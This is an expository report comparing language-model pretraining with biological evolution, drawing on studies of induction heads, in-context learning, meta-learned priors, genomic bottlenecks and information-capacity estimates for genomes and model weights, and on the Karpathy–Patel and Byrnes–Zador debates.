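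These networks show what a transformer can do, but they were trained only on regression problems, so language models may work differently. Researchers who looked inside language models found a different mechanism, the induction head. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. One part of the network, in an early layer, marks each position with the token that came before it, so C carries the mark "preceded by B". A second part, in a later layer, uses the final B to find the position with that mark, which is C, and raises the probability that C comes next. This works for any tokens, including ones that have never appeared together before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that in a small model, disabling these heads damages in-context learning. The heads also form abruptly during training, at about the point where in-context learning sharply improves.

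Induction heads, which copy what followed the same token earlier in the text, seem to be a step toward a more complex mechanism in larger models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different heads in 12 language models. The ability to learn from a few examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. These heads compute a compact summary of the task the examples illustrate, and many of them began as induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the network find the more complex one.

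Researchers have identified several mechanisms, but nobody has shown that a single algorithm underlies them all. For Patel's objection, the existence of these mechanisms matters more than whether they share an algorithm. A procedure that finds and continues a pattern in arbitrary symbols is not a fact about the world, and pretraining produces it without being designed to. A function vector is harder to classify because a network could compute one either by working out a new task or by recognising an old one.

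### Recognising a source or learning a new one

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, separated recognition from learning by controlling how varied the training data were. They trained a two-layer network to predict the next state in sequences that moved at random among ten states. A table gave the probability of moving from each state to each of the others, and the training data came from a fixed number of these tables.

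When there were few tables in training, the network memorised them. It used the sequence to identify the table and then looked up the answer. This takes less data than estimating a table from scratch, but it fails on tables that weren't in training. When there were many tables, the network developed an induction-head circuit that counted what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which worked on new tables too. With an intermediate number of tables, the network generalised at first, then switched to memorising with more training. Above a second threshold in the number of tables, it never switched, apparently because it could no longer store and retrieve so many tables reliably.

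Judged only by their behaviour, both networks adapt to their context with fixed weights. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks or recognising familiar ones. These two networks show that the same architecture can do either, depending on its training data.

*Predictability Shapes Adaptation* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) approached the same choice through evolutionary biology. Some traits are fixed in the genes, such as the song that certain birds develop even when raised in isolation. Others respond to the surroundings. A water flea, for example, grows a protective helmet only when it detects chemicals from a predator. Biologists expect fixed traits where the environment is stable, and flexible ones where it changes and offers reliable cues about what to do. Ku and colleagues likened fixed traits to what a transformer stores in its weights, and flexible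 ones to in-context learning.

They trained small four-layer transformers on two tasks. In one, the network saw ten points from a wave-shaped curve and had to predict another. In the other, it saw two handwritten characters, each labelled 0 or 1, and had to label a third that matched one of them. In both tasks they could vary how much the right answers changed between one training batch and the next (stability), and how often the examples in the prompt were noisy or wrong (reliability). To find out what a network relied on, they gave it a clean prompt from a new task, in which the examples pointed to one answer and the current state of the training environment pointed to another. The study included 819 training runs, counting repeats.

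The results mostly matched the biology. Reliable examples led networks to use the prompt, particularly when the environment kept changing. As the environment approached perfect stability, networks abruptly switched to relying on their weights. One clear exception was the character task, where networks could keep using the prompt even when the labels never changed, as long as the examples were always right. Biologists would expect an animal to lose a flexible response it didn't need, because maintaining it takes resources.

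Networks also switched strategy during training. With 1,623 characters and stable labels, they used the prompt first and memorised the labels later. Ku and colleagues compare this with genetic assimilation, in which generations of selection fix a response that once needed a trigger. In a classic experiment, fruit flies developed altered wing veins after heat shock, and eventually their descendants had them without the shock. With only 100 characters, networks relied on their weights first and then moved towards the prompt. In the 2026 conference version, Ku and colleagues say such switches depend on which strategy is best in the long run and which is easier for training to find.

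The tasks are tiny compared with language, and Ku and colleagues claim only that the two systems solve a similar problem, not that their underlying processes are alike. Still, the study gives a good reason to expect training on ordinary text to produce both stored knowledge and the ability to learn from context. The capital of France is the same in nearly every document, so storing it helps a network predict text. The names in a short story or the variables in a computer program change from one document to the next, but a network can reliably learn them from the document itself.

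### A prior without a language

A stricter test of Patel's objection is whether training can give a network the ability to learn without giving it knowledge of what it will have to learn. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried this with MAML. They wrote a program, only 21 kilobytes long, that generates formal languages and favours simple rules. A formal language is a set of strings defined by an abstract rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They then trained a network on 25,000 of these languages. For each language, a copy of the network trained on some strings and was tested on others, and the outer loop adjusted the original network based on the copy's test results.

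McCoy and Griffiths tested the resulting network, which they call "prior-trained", on 56 languages that were new to it. An ordinary network with the same architecture needed about ten times as many examples as a specialised Bayesian program to reach a given score. The prior-trained network came close to matching the Bayesian program, and it learned each language in at most two and a half minutes, while the program took up to seven days.

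They then trained both networks on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. The inherited prior made little difference. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, was 19.67 with the prior and 19.75 without it. The prior helped more when there was less text. For one small network trained on 1/32 of the text, perplexity was 51.2 with the prior and 57.4 without it. The prior also helped with nested phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", which resemble the repetition in the formal languages.

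McCoy and Griffiths make the same distinction as Patel. They describe pretraining as learning and their own method as learning to learn, and they consider any effect of pretraining on a network's biases a by-product. A network they simply pretrained on the pooled 25,000 languages did substantially worse than the meta-trained one. This is evidence against the idea that pretraining is as good as meta-learning, but the test somewhat favoured meta-learning because it measured how fast the weights adapt under further gradient descent, which is exactly what MAML optimises. Next-token prediction rewards learning within the context, while the weights stay fixed.

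The prior may be weaker than it looked. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) trained one of the published networks on each test language for longer than the original 6 to 15 passes through the data. Its predictions on new strings got worse, most clearly where few of the test strings had appeared in training. They also argue that the original score was too generous because it considered only the 25 most common strings of a language. One language consists of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 of each letter, the network correctly predicted where a string should end only up to 38 of each letter. With 100,000 strings, the limit rose to 45. The Bayesian program had found the actual rule, which works for any length.

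Well and colleagues conclude that MAML supplies a good starting point but not a prior, because a true Bayesian prior keeps constraining the learner however long it trains. This report uses a looser definition, under which a prior is whatever a learner brings to a task, so favourable starting weights count. But their experiments show that the advantage from such weights can fade, and that a network can learn quickly without learning the underlying rule.

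### Pretraining on patterns that mean nothing

Other researchers have kept ordinary next-token prediction and changed the data. They train a network on abstract sequences, then on text, and measure how much text the first stage saves. *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) summarises the results so far. Hu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on formal languages first, and it reached the same loss on text with 33% fewer tokens. Jiang and colleagues used data from simple procedures, and their models needed only 55 to 86% of the original data. Training on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that repeatedly update according to a fixed rule, also helps, and rules on the border between order and chaos help most. None of this material contains facts about the world, so the models must be learning something more like a skill, such as keeping track of open brackets.

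People designed the data in all these studies, but Gu and colleagues automated the design. They draw the same analogy as Karpathy, using a newborn wildebeest instead of a zebra, and they looked for compact programs that would do for a transformer what DNA does for the animal. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rewrites a program that generates training sequences. A small network trains on the output and then on the real task, and the new program is kept only if the network does at least as well as the best so far. The search considers about ten programs. To save computation, it carries one network's weights over from each accepted program to the next, which is a little like letting animals inherit what their parents learned. For the final comparison, however, a new network starts from random weights and receives only the program's output.

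That comparison included four kinds of puzzle. Each network had the same amount of training on the puzzle itself, and the figures are the share of test puzzles it solved.

| Puzzle | No abstract pretraining | Program written by people | Program found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks) | 0% | 1.9% | 21.6% |
| 8-puzzle (sliding tiles) | 1.4% | 17.2% | 24.6% |
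| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 0.7% | 1.9% | 8.6% |
| Countdown (reaching a target number) | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.1% |

The Blocksworld average hides large differences between runs, some of which solved many puzzles and others none. Compared with no abstract pretraining, the searched programs also lowered perplexity on three of four collections of text and code, and made no difference on the fourth.

The successful programs evidently worked mainly because of their general structure, rather than knowledge of a particular task. Gu and colleagues repeated the Blocksworld search without revealing the task and gave the language model only its own programs and their scores. Its programs contained no rules about planning, but the resulting networks solved 19.6% of the puzzles, about as many as in the original search. Programs developed for Blocksworld or Sokoban also worked about as well on text as programs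 developed for text.

This is limited evidence about large models. The networks had 0.69 million parameters, and the advantage over other abstract data was 0.78 to 1.55 points of perplexity after 2,000 steps on real text, but only 0.06 to 0.14 after 20,000. For a fixed amount of training, the advantage also shrank as networks grew. The search also depended on human text, because the language model that proposed the programs had learned from a great deal of it.

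Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich went furthest in removing knowledge from pretraining. Their 300-million-parameter model was never trained on text. Each training sequence came from a different randomly generated system of a few dozen interconnected variables. Each system was used for only one sequence, so the model couldn't rely on memorising specific systems and could improve only by getting better at working out unfamiliar ones. They then froze the weights and gave the model Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean.

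The model's prediction loss started at eight bits per byte, which is no better than chance, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language, after a million bytes of context (about 200,000 words of English). The languages aren't directly comparable, because some scripts use three bytes for a character and others use one. The same weights compressed source code, protein sequences, piano music and recorded speech better than standard compression programs. The model also learned to identify the larger of two numerals, with 97% accuracy when one number was half the other and 68% when they were close together. It never did better than chance on the binary digits of π, because nothing in the digits reveals the rule that generates them.

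This is the nearest thing so far to Karpathy's cognitive core, a network that can learn a language's patterns but starts with none of them. Its predictions are still weak by current standards. Even after a million bytes, it does worse than ordinary language models trained on trillions of tokens, and predicting Wikipedia's spelling and phrasing falls far short of understanding an article. Real text also influenced the design, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of their random systems according to how well the model then predicted such text.

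### Learning in context from DNA

Those two experiments used data that researchers built to encourage learning. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra et al., 2025) tests whether in-context learning also arises by itself in natural data other than human language. It compares Evo2, a family of models that predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, with Qwen3, a family of language models. The largest Evo2 model has 40 billion parameters and took 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP to train, close to the 3.2 × 10^24 of the largest Qwen3 model in the study.

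Breslow and colleagues needed tests that would work in both DNA and text, so they wrote 100 rules for turning one string of eight binary digits into another, such as reversing it or flipping every digit. They wrote the 0s and 1s as two of the four DNA letters for Evo2 and as two randomly chosen numerals for Qwen3. Each model was given between 1 and 128 examples of a rule and then had to apply it to a new string.

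Accuracy in both model families rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models were right more than 40% of the time, and the largest Qwen3 model about 35%. Always guessing the most common output did worse and didn't improve with more examples. The DNA models' lead is weak evidence that they learn better from examples, because long strings of a few repeated symbols look much more like DNA than like ordinary text. Qwen3 often failed even to copy a string in this format, though it copies strings easily when the examples have a familiar layout.

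The important result is that Evo2 can learn in context at all. It was trained only on DNA, so it has no stored knowledge of digit-flipping to retrieve and must be working out at least some of the rules from the examples. In-context learning therefore doesn't require training on human writing, with its lessons and worked exercises. Breslow and colleagues think that predicting any sufficiently large and richly patterned body of data may be enough.

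### How general is the learner?

The strong form of Patel's objection fails because pretraining gives a model procedures for learning as well as facts. These procedures work on invented symbols, on rules that were not in the training data, and even on languages the model had never seen.

How widely a network can learn depends on what it trained on. Breslow and colleagues cite an experiment by Yadlowsky and colleagues in which a transformer trained on straight lines and cosine curves could learn either from examples but failed on a combination of the two. Language models generalise far more broadly, probably because their training data contain far more kinds of pattern. The experiment by Gibson and colleagues supports this, since more varied data caused the network to shift from recognising sources to learning new ones. How general a learner a text corpus produces therefore depends on how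 varied the problems implicit in the text are, and the corpus may not cover skills people seldom write down. In-context learning is also temporary, and whether it can replace a lifetime of learning is a separate question.

It is less clear that the learner would be better off without the knowledge. In the Bayesian formula, a predictor can settle on the right source after a few tokens because it knows which sources are common. Without this knowledge it can still learn, but it needs more data, as the least-squares column of the regression table shows. The model that learned Wikipedia from scratch needed hundreds of thousands of words to reach a level that an ordinary language model exceeds from the first paragraph. Karpathy may be right that some memorised material does more harm than good, but none of these experiments removes knowledge from a large language model and shows that the model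 learns better afterwards.

If acquiring a learning procedure is the part of pretraining that corresponds to evolution, that part may use only a small share of the computation. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's model took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP to train on 150 billion tokens, by the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token. That is roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A much more capable learner would presumably need more, and nobody has measured how much of the computation in a large pretraining run goes to learning to learn and how much goes to storing facts.

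## How much information passes through a genome, a training run and a context window?

Patel based his objection to Karpathy on the contrast between the "three gigabytes of DNA" that a person inherits and the weights of a language model, which are already the finished brain. Counting both in bits shows how large the difference is and helps locate where the comparison between pretraining and evolution fails.

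### A genome and a brain

The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 base pairs. Each is one of four letters and takes two bits to record, so *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) gives the genome's maximum capacity as 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. Patel's three gigabytes is probably the size of the same sequence saved as plain text, with one byte per letter. The genome's real information content is probably much smaller than the maximum, because much of the sequence is more or less random. Biologists can detect selection on less than 15% of it, although weak effects spread over the rest might add up to a substantial amount.

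A genome has ample room to specify the wiring of a very simple animal. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, consider a worm with 302 neurons. A complete table of which neurons connect to which takes 302², or about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome could hold two thousand such tables. The human genome is only about thirty times longer than the worm's, but the human cortex has about 10^10 neurons. Identifying one of them takes 33 bits, so a list of 10^14 connections would need more than 10^15 bits. Shuvaev and colleagues conclude that the genome is too small by a factor of 10^5 to 10^6. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the factor at a million or more. Even the lower estimate in *Lost in translation*, which allows a single bit for each of 10^14 synapses, is about 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

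Neuroscientists call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. DNA can't contain a wiring diagram of the cortex, so it must contain rules for growing the wiring. Such rules can be very short. For example, "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to lay out a grid of any size.

### What the weights can hold

Patel did not name a specific model when he made the comparison with the genome, but elsewhere in the interview he used Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits per weight, its file takes up 140 gigabytes. Researchers have tried to measure capacity directly because file size overstates how much information a network contains.

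In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style networks on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carried 11 bits, so each sequence contained 704 bits. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so a network can only memorise them. A network that has memorised a sequence gives it a higher probability than chance would, and that gain, converted into bits, measures how much information the weights hold about the sequence. Morris and colleagues enlarged the data set until the total across all sequences levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing the weights at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

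At 3.6 bits per weight, Llama 3 70B could hold 2.5 × 10^11 bits, about 31 gigabytes, or as much as 42 human genomes. This extrapolates a long way, since the networks in the random-data test had at most 20 million weights. Other set-ups also give different figures:

- Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found about 2 bits per weight with invented facts, and 0.7 after they rounded each weight to four bits.
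- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits for one adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a pretrained model.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' method with a different family of networks and got about 0.8.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a plausible range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues regard their own figure as a lower bound, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data. But even 0.8 bits per weight would give Llama 3 70B the capacity of nine human genomes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model a tenth of that size could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. That is over twice what the human genome could hold if every letter carried information.

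### How fast selection adds information

If each pair of parents has four offspring and two survive to breed, selection halves the possibilities, which amounts to one bit of information. With *n* offspring per pair, selection provides log₂(*n*/2) bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky's example in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* is a pair with 16 children, which gives three bits.

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) argues that this limit applies to everything selection adds to a species in one generation, from its immune system to its behaviour, so the brain gets only a share. Worden estimates that animals with brains have gone through 100 million generations. At a tenth of a bit per generation, they would have accumulated ten million bits of brain design, or 1.25 megabytes. On this view, the last two million years, when the human brain grew rapidly, contributed at most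 a few percent of its design.

The physicist David MacKay had calculated a much higher rate for species that reproduce sexually. In MacKay's model, as Worden describes it, a genome is a string of *G* bits, each good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. Among random genomes, this number has a standard deviation of √*G*/2. If only the fitter half breed, the average rises by about 0.4√*G*. Sex then shuffles the parents' genomes and restores the variation, so the next generation can gain about as much again. For a genome of 10^8 bits, the gain is thousands of bits per generation. Without sex, the population relies on new mutations and gains about one bit per generation.

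Worden considers the model absurd because the benefits of good genes don't simply add up. A chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails, and a brain circuit is useless if its cells connect incorrectly, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. In Worden's example, a new trait needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. The trait has to evolve in small steps, each taking about 130 generations to spread, and the average rate is 0.03 bits per generation.

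Hledík and colleagues later proved a general limit that accounts for much of this disagreement. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes away from what chance and mutation would produce. One generation can add at most

*k* × *N* × *C* bits

where *N* is the population size, *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction with selection on both parents, and *C* measures how unequally the members of the population reproduce. With 10,000 breeding individuals and a modest *C* of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened. Selection approaches the limit only when it acts weakly on a great many sites at once. When it acts strongly on a single site, it yields as little as one bit per unit of *C*,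 and they trace the older, stricter limits to calculations that left out the role of chance.

They also help with a dispute over Yudkowsky's claim that the DNA that matters in a human must fit into 25 megabytes. A commenter on *Surely the cumulative power of natural selection is beyond human intelligence?* objected that the argument confuses a bit of selection, which halves the possibilities, with a bit of storage. The distinction matters because one bit of selection may be spread across many letters of DNA, and recombination allows selection to maintain more than the older arguments assumed.

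The true rate could therefore be anywhere from a small fraction of a bit to a few hundred bits per generation. At 600 bits per generation, the genome would be full after ten million generations, and its length would then be a tighter limit than the rate.

### Bits per token

Text supplies information much faster than selection does. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one token carries at most 17 bits (2^17 is about 131,000), and only if the network gives every token the same probability. If the network gave the right token a probability of one quarter, the token carries two bits. At two bits each, Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens supplied 3 × 10^13 bits. That is 300,000 times what selection would add in 100 million generations at one bit per generation, and 500 times what it would add at 600 bits per generation.

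Prediction errors are also more specific than an animal's early death, which doesn't reveal which gene was at fault. (Reinforcement learning, with one score per rollout, is closer to selection here.)

Little of this information stays in the weights, and Patel wondered whether that explains why models seem more intelligent when they learn in context than when they draw on their training. He divided the size of Llama 3 70B's weights by the number of training tokens:

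70 × 10^9 weights × 16 bits ÷ 15 × 10^12 tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token

As it processes a context window, the model caches numbers computed from every earlier token so that attention can compare them with the current token. Llama 3 70B stores 2,048 of them per token in each of its 80 layers. At two bytes per number, that comes to 320 kilobytes, or 2.6 million bits, per token. Patel concluded that the model takes in 35 million times as much information per token in context as in pretraining.

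But this compares storage rather than information. The model calculates the cache from the text, so the cache can't contain more information about the text than the text itself does, which is at most 17 bits per token. The weights also contain less information than their file size suggests. At 3.6 bits per weight, they have room for only 0.017 bits per training token. These corrections reduce the ratio from 35 million to about 1,000, or to roughly 100 if a typical token carries two bits.

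Even a factor of 100 is consistent with Karpathy's reply. He told Patel that what a model retains from training is a "hazy recollection", while the contents of its context window are more like working memory. A model's answers about a book are often roughly right, and they get much better when the user pastes in the relevant chapter. The cache is so large because it holds the results of computations already done on each token, in a form the network can use immediately.

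The context window holds more per token than the weights do, but far less in total:

| Where the information is | Storage | Information it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 750 MB | 750 MB at the very most |
| Synapses of one brain | not comparable | 12.5 TB, at one bit per synapse |
| Weights of Llama 3 70B | 140 GB | 31 GB, at 3.6 bits per weight |
| Context of 100,000 tokens | 33 GB of cache | 0.2 MB at most |

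Language models reverse the proportions found in biology. A brain can store more than 10,000 times as much information as the genome, whereas a model's weights can store more than 100,000 times as much as its context. A commenter on the blog post *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* used a similar contrast to dispute the post's comparison of a network's weights to DNA and a conversation to a lifetime. The commenter guessed that 99.9% of what human synapses store comes from experience, which would make the weights resemble synapses and the context resemble short-term memory.

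The post's author came to agree with most of this, but still distrusted the argument from size because a short computer program can expand into a very long one and many synapses may be redundant. This reservation seems fair, since the genome's capacity limits how many separate facts a person can inherit, but not how much of an adult's ability depends on the inherited rules.

### Networks with a narrow inheritance

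Shuvaev and colleagues in Anthony Zador's group at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory built an artificial genomic bottleneck. Every neuron in their main network has a binary label. A much smaller network, the "genome", takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the main network's initial weights. The main network then trains briefly on a task, the small one learns to approximate the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

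A genome with 322 times fewer parameters than the main network produced a network that recognised 94% of handwritten digits before any training of its own. Full training reached 98%, and guessing would score 10%. At 1,038-fold compression, the score before training was 79%. On small colour photographs, 92-fold compression gave 76%, compared with 89% after full training. A network that played the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its skill at about 3,500-fold compression.

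To the researchers' surprise, the inheritance gave the photograph networks a head start, but from any given score they improved at the same rate as networks that had started at random. Whether the inheritance helped with a new task depended on the task. The digit genome slightly slowed learning on clothing pictures, while the photograph genome helped with house numbers as much as a full copy of the weights did. Compression also seems to have discouraged tricks. Simulated cheetahs that learned from scratch often tumbled or slid on their backs to move, but those with a compressed inheritance ran normally and adapted sooner when gravity increased by half.

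*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to networks built from repeated modules. A small network generates the connections between modules for a memory task. As the task became harder and the main network grew, the small one stayed almost the same size. The networks it produced also withstood random damage better when their modules were small. In this small example, a short set of rules wired a much larger network, though the connections inside each module came from ordinary training.

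Neither experiment improves the genome the way natural selection does. Shuvaev and colleagues call their method a form of Lamarckian evolution because it writes what a network learned during its lifetime back into the genome. Animals can't do this, so their genomes have to improve using much less information.

Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, gave language models a narrow inheritance. They trained a model with 124 million weights on 4 billion tokens, removed the 20% of weights closest to zero, and reset the rest to one fixed size, keeping only their signs. Repeating this over six generations left a quarter of the original connections, in a pattern they call a connectome. A new model started from this pattern and trained on a different set of 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, roughly what a child encounters by the age of ten.

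The pruned network predicted text better than a full network that started from random weights and saw the same 100 million tokens. It also did better on two standard tests, one of everyday situations and one of academic knowledge. A random pattern with equally few connections did worse than either network, so the advantage came from which connections survived pruning. The pruned network also matched human reading times and brain responses at least as well as the controls did. In a further trial, a larger model pruned from 417 million weights to 109 million did about as well after 100 million tokens as a full 124-million-weight model did after training on the 4-billion-token set. However, the larger model's earlier generations had needed the large data set, so only the final generation used less data.

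A pattern that keeps a quarter of the connections can carry more information than that fraction suggests. Each possible connection is absent, positive or negative, so the pattern can carry up to 1.06 bits per original weight, or about 16 megabytes in total. That is nearly a third of the full model's capacity, which is 3.6 bits per weight. The human genome has about 0.00006 bits per synapse.

Kotar and Tuckute's models learned faster but weren't good at the start. Shuvaev and colleagues found the opposite, probably because they optimised performance before training, while Kotar and Tuckute kept the connections that mattered after training. A zebra needs to inherit both initial skill, so it can run within an hour of birth, and the ability to learn quickly, so it can get to know its surroundings.

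Midler and Vazquez (2026) restricted a different part of the process in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. They evolved the starting weights of networks that each trained briefly on a classification task. Which networks had offspring depended on their scores after training, but the offspring inherited slightly altered copies of the starting weights, without anything their parents had learned. What a network learned could therefore affect the next generation only through its score, as in natural selection. Over 4,000 generations, the networks barely improved within their short lifetimes. Yet when Midler and Vazquez trained them for longer, they mastered the task about ten times faster than before.

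The journal eLife called the work useful but the evidence incomplete. One public reviewer said that passing on a complete set of weights is an implausible model of inheritance, and asked for a comparison with networks that only alternate between brief training and random noise. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much selection contributed. The other reviewer thought the method was essentially a known variant of MAML with a genetic algorithm as its outer loop, and suspected that evolution had only pushed the representations of all the examples apart. That would make this one task easy to finish without producing a better learner in general. The study can't rule this out because the networks evolved on a single task.

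### Where pretraining compresses

Pretraining is a compressed version of evolution in time and computation. It takes months instead of hundreds of millions of years, and Llama 3 70B needed about 6 × 10^24 FLOP (at six FLOP per weight per token), compared with 10^41 for the evolution anchor. But the inherited weights are not compressed in the way a genome is. A developer can copy them all exactly and use them at once, without first having to grow a brain from a short set of rules.

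Pretraining has its own bottleneck, between the text and the weights. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real text, the networks memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, and only then began to learn patterns that helped with new passages. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that the genome's small size had a similar effect on evolution, by favouring wiring that is useful in many situations. The pressure on a language model is weaker, because its weights can hold an encyclopaedia's worth of facts as well as general procedures. This helps explain how pretraining can produce the mixture of knowledge and learning ability that Patel and Karpathy argued about.

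The size of a genome or a trained model is a poor guide to the computation needed to find it. Llama 3 70B can hold about forty times as much information as the human genome, yet its training took less than a ten-quadrillionth of the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor. A forecaster who starts from the genome's 750 megabytes, as Cotra does in her genome anchor, still has to assume how much useful feedback each step of the search provides and how long that feedback takes to arrive.

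## Is evolution closer to designing a learning algorithm than to training a network?

Patel suggested to Karpathy that evolution found the brain's learning algorithm rather than its knowledge. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, has developed this view most fully. He compares evolution to the work of AI researchers, who choose a network's architecture, the rule that updates its weights and the score that training is meant to improve. He compares the training run that follows, including pretraining, to a single lifetime.

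### The genome as training code

In the March 2021 post *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares the human genome with the code that engineers write to train a program, so the engineers take the role of evolution. A commenter on *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* likewise equated evolution with "grad student descent", a joking name for finding good designs by having students try things. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman takes the opposite position in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*.

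| Biology | Buckman's counterpart | Byrnes's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Pretraining by gradient descent | Engineers' work on learning algorithms |
| Genome | Trained weights | Training code |
| Learning during a lifetime | In-context learning | The training run |
| What an adult knows | What the model has picked up from its context | Trained weights |

Byrnes's case rests partly on the claim that automated search works best on algorithms that are quick to run and too complicated for a person to write. An image classifier, for example, runs thousands of times a second and has to capture what trucks look like from every angle. A learning algorithm can take weeks on a supercomputer to evaluate, but its principles are simple, such as that things seen before tend to recur and that large things consist of smaller ones. Byrnes therefore expects people to write the learning algorithm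 and leave the knowledge to training. Gu and colleagues ran into the same problem with testing when they automated the design of abstract training data, because fully testing each candidate would have meant pretraining a new transformer.

GPT-3 is an awkward case for this argument, as Byrnes acknowledged, because gradient descent found its procedure for learning in context and nobody wrote it. He doubted that a procedure of this kind would take a model to human-level intelligence, for two reasons. First, a network trained to answer questions about a biology textbook can succeed by learning as it reads or by already knowing the material, and the more it knows, the less pressure there is to learn. Evolution avoided this problem because a genome has no room for the textbook. Second, developers would have to solve the same problem twice, once with gradient descent and again inside the network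 it trains.

The first reason now looks weak, since Gibson and colleagues found that sufficiently varied training data push networks towards learning from context. The second still matters, because a network that learns a little from its context may not be able to learn a whole subject that way.

### What can a newborn's brain do?

Byrnes's comparison also depends on a claim about biology. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, revised in January 2026, he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume starts out producing signals that help the animal no more often than chance would, and becomes useful only by learning. This part includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth.

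On Byrnes's view, learning from scratch still relies on the genome for the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns. Convolutional networks for image recognition also start with built-in structure. They apply the same small filters at every position in a picture, so whatever a network learns about a cat in one corner also works in the others. That layout is a strong prior, but the network's weights start out random, and it recognises nothing until it has trained.

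If Byrnes is right, Karpathy's newborn zebra can run because of circuits outside its cortex. Mice, for instance, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to one that makes them flee. Evolution can clearly build such circuits, but that isn't evidence that it also gives the cortex useful starting weights.

Byrnes points out that regions of cortex that handle vision, sound and language have broadly similar structures, as they might if one learning algorithm were working on different inputs. In the cerebellum, Byrnes points to the roughly 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations. Even if the whole human genome described only these cells, it would contain only about an eighth of a bit for each, so their fine wiring is probably random, and later cells have to learn which combinations are useful. Comparable wiring does differ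 between genetically identical fruit flies. Byrnes also cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond.

Byrnes concedes that evidence from babies is hard to interpret. A three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, and researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue. Most of his confidence comes from using the hypothesis to explain many other facts about the brain, which gives other people little to check. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides would probably reject the hypothesis.

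Byrnes also argued in the 2021 post that people must acquire nearly all their knowledge during their lives, because the genome is so small compared with the number of synapses. A reader pointed out that counting synapses doesn't measure information, and Byrnes agreed that 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. He still thinks the conclusion holds under very conservative assumptions. It probably does for facts, but less clearly for abilities, which can depend on short inherited rules.

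In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the best-known case for the other side, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, and colts walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Selection should favour innate behaviour, because a species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth will breed sooner and lose fewer young than one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. An artificial network has no such inheritance, so its training has to cover both what an animal gets from evolution and what an animal learns. Zador suggested that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning".

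Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a single unit, although innate behaviour in the brainstem is compatible with a cortex that learns from scratch. Their views are closer than this suggests, because Zador too holds that the genome encodes wiring rules rather than behaviours, and that its small size may favour generic rules. He contrasts this with machine learning, where developers who reuse a network usually copy most or all of its weights. He also recommends network architecture as a target for improvement. These points fit a comparison of evolution to designing a learning algorithm at least as well as a comparison to pretraining.

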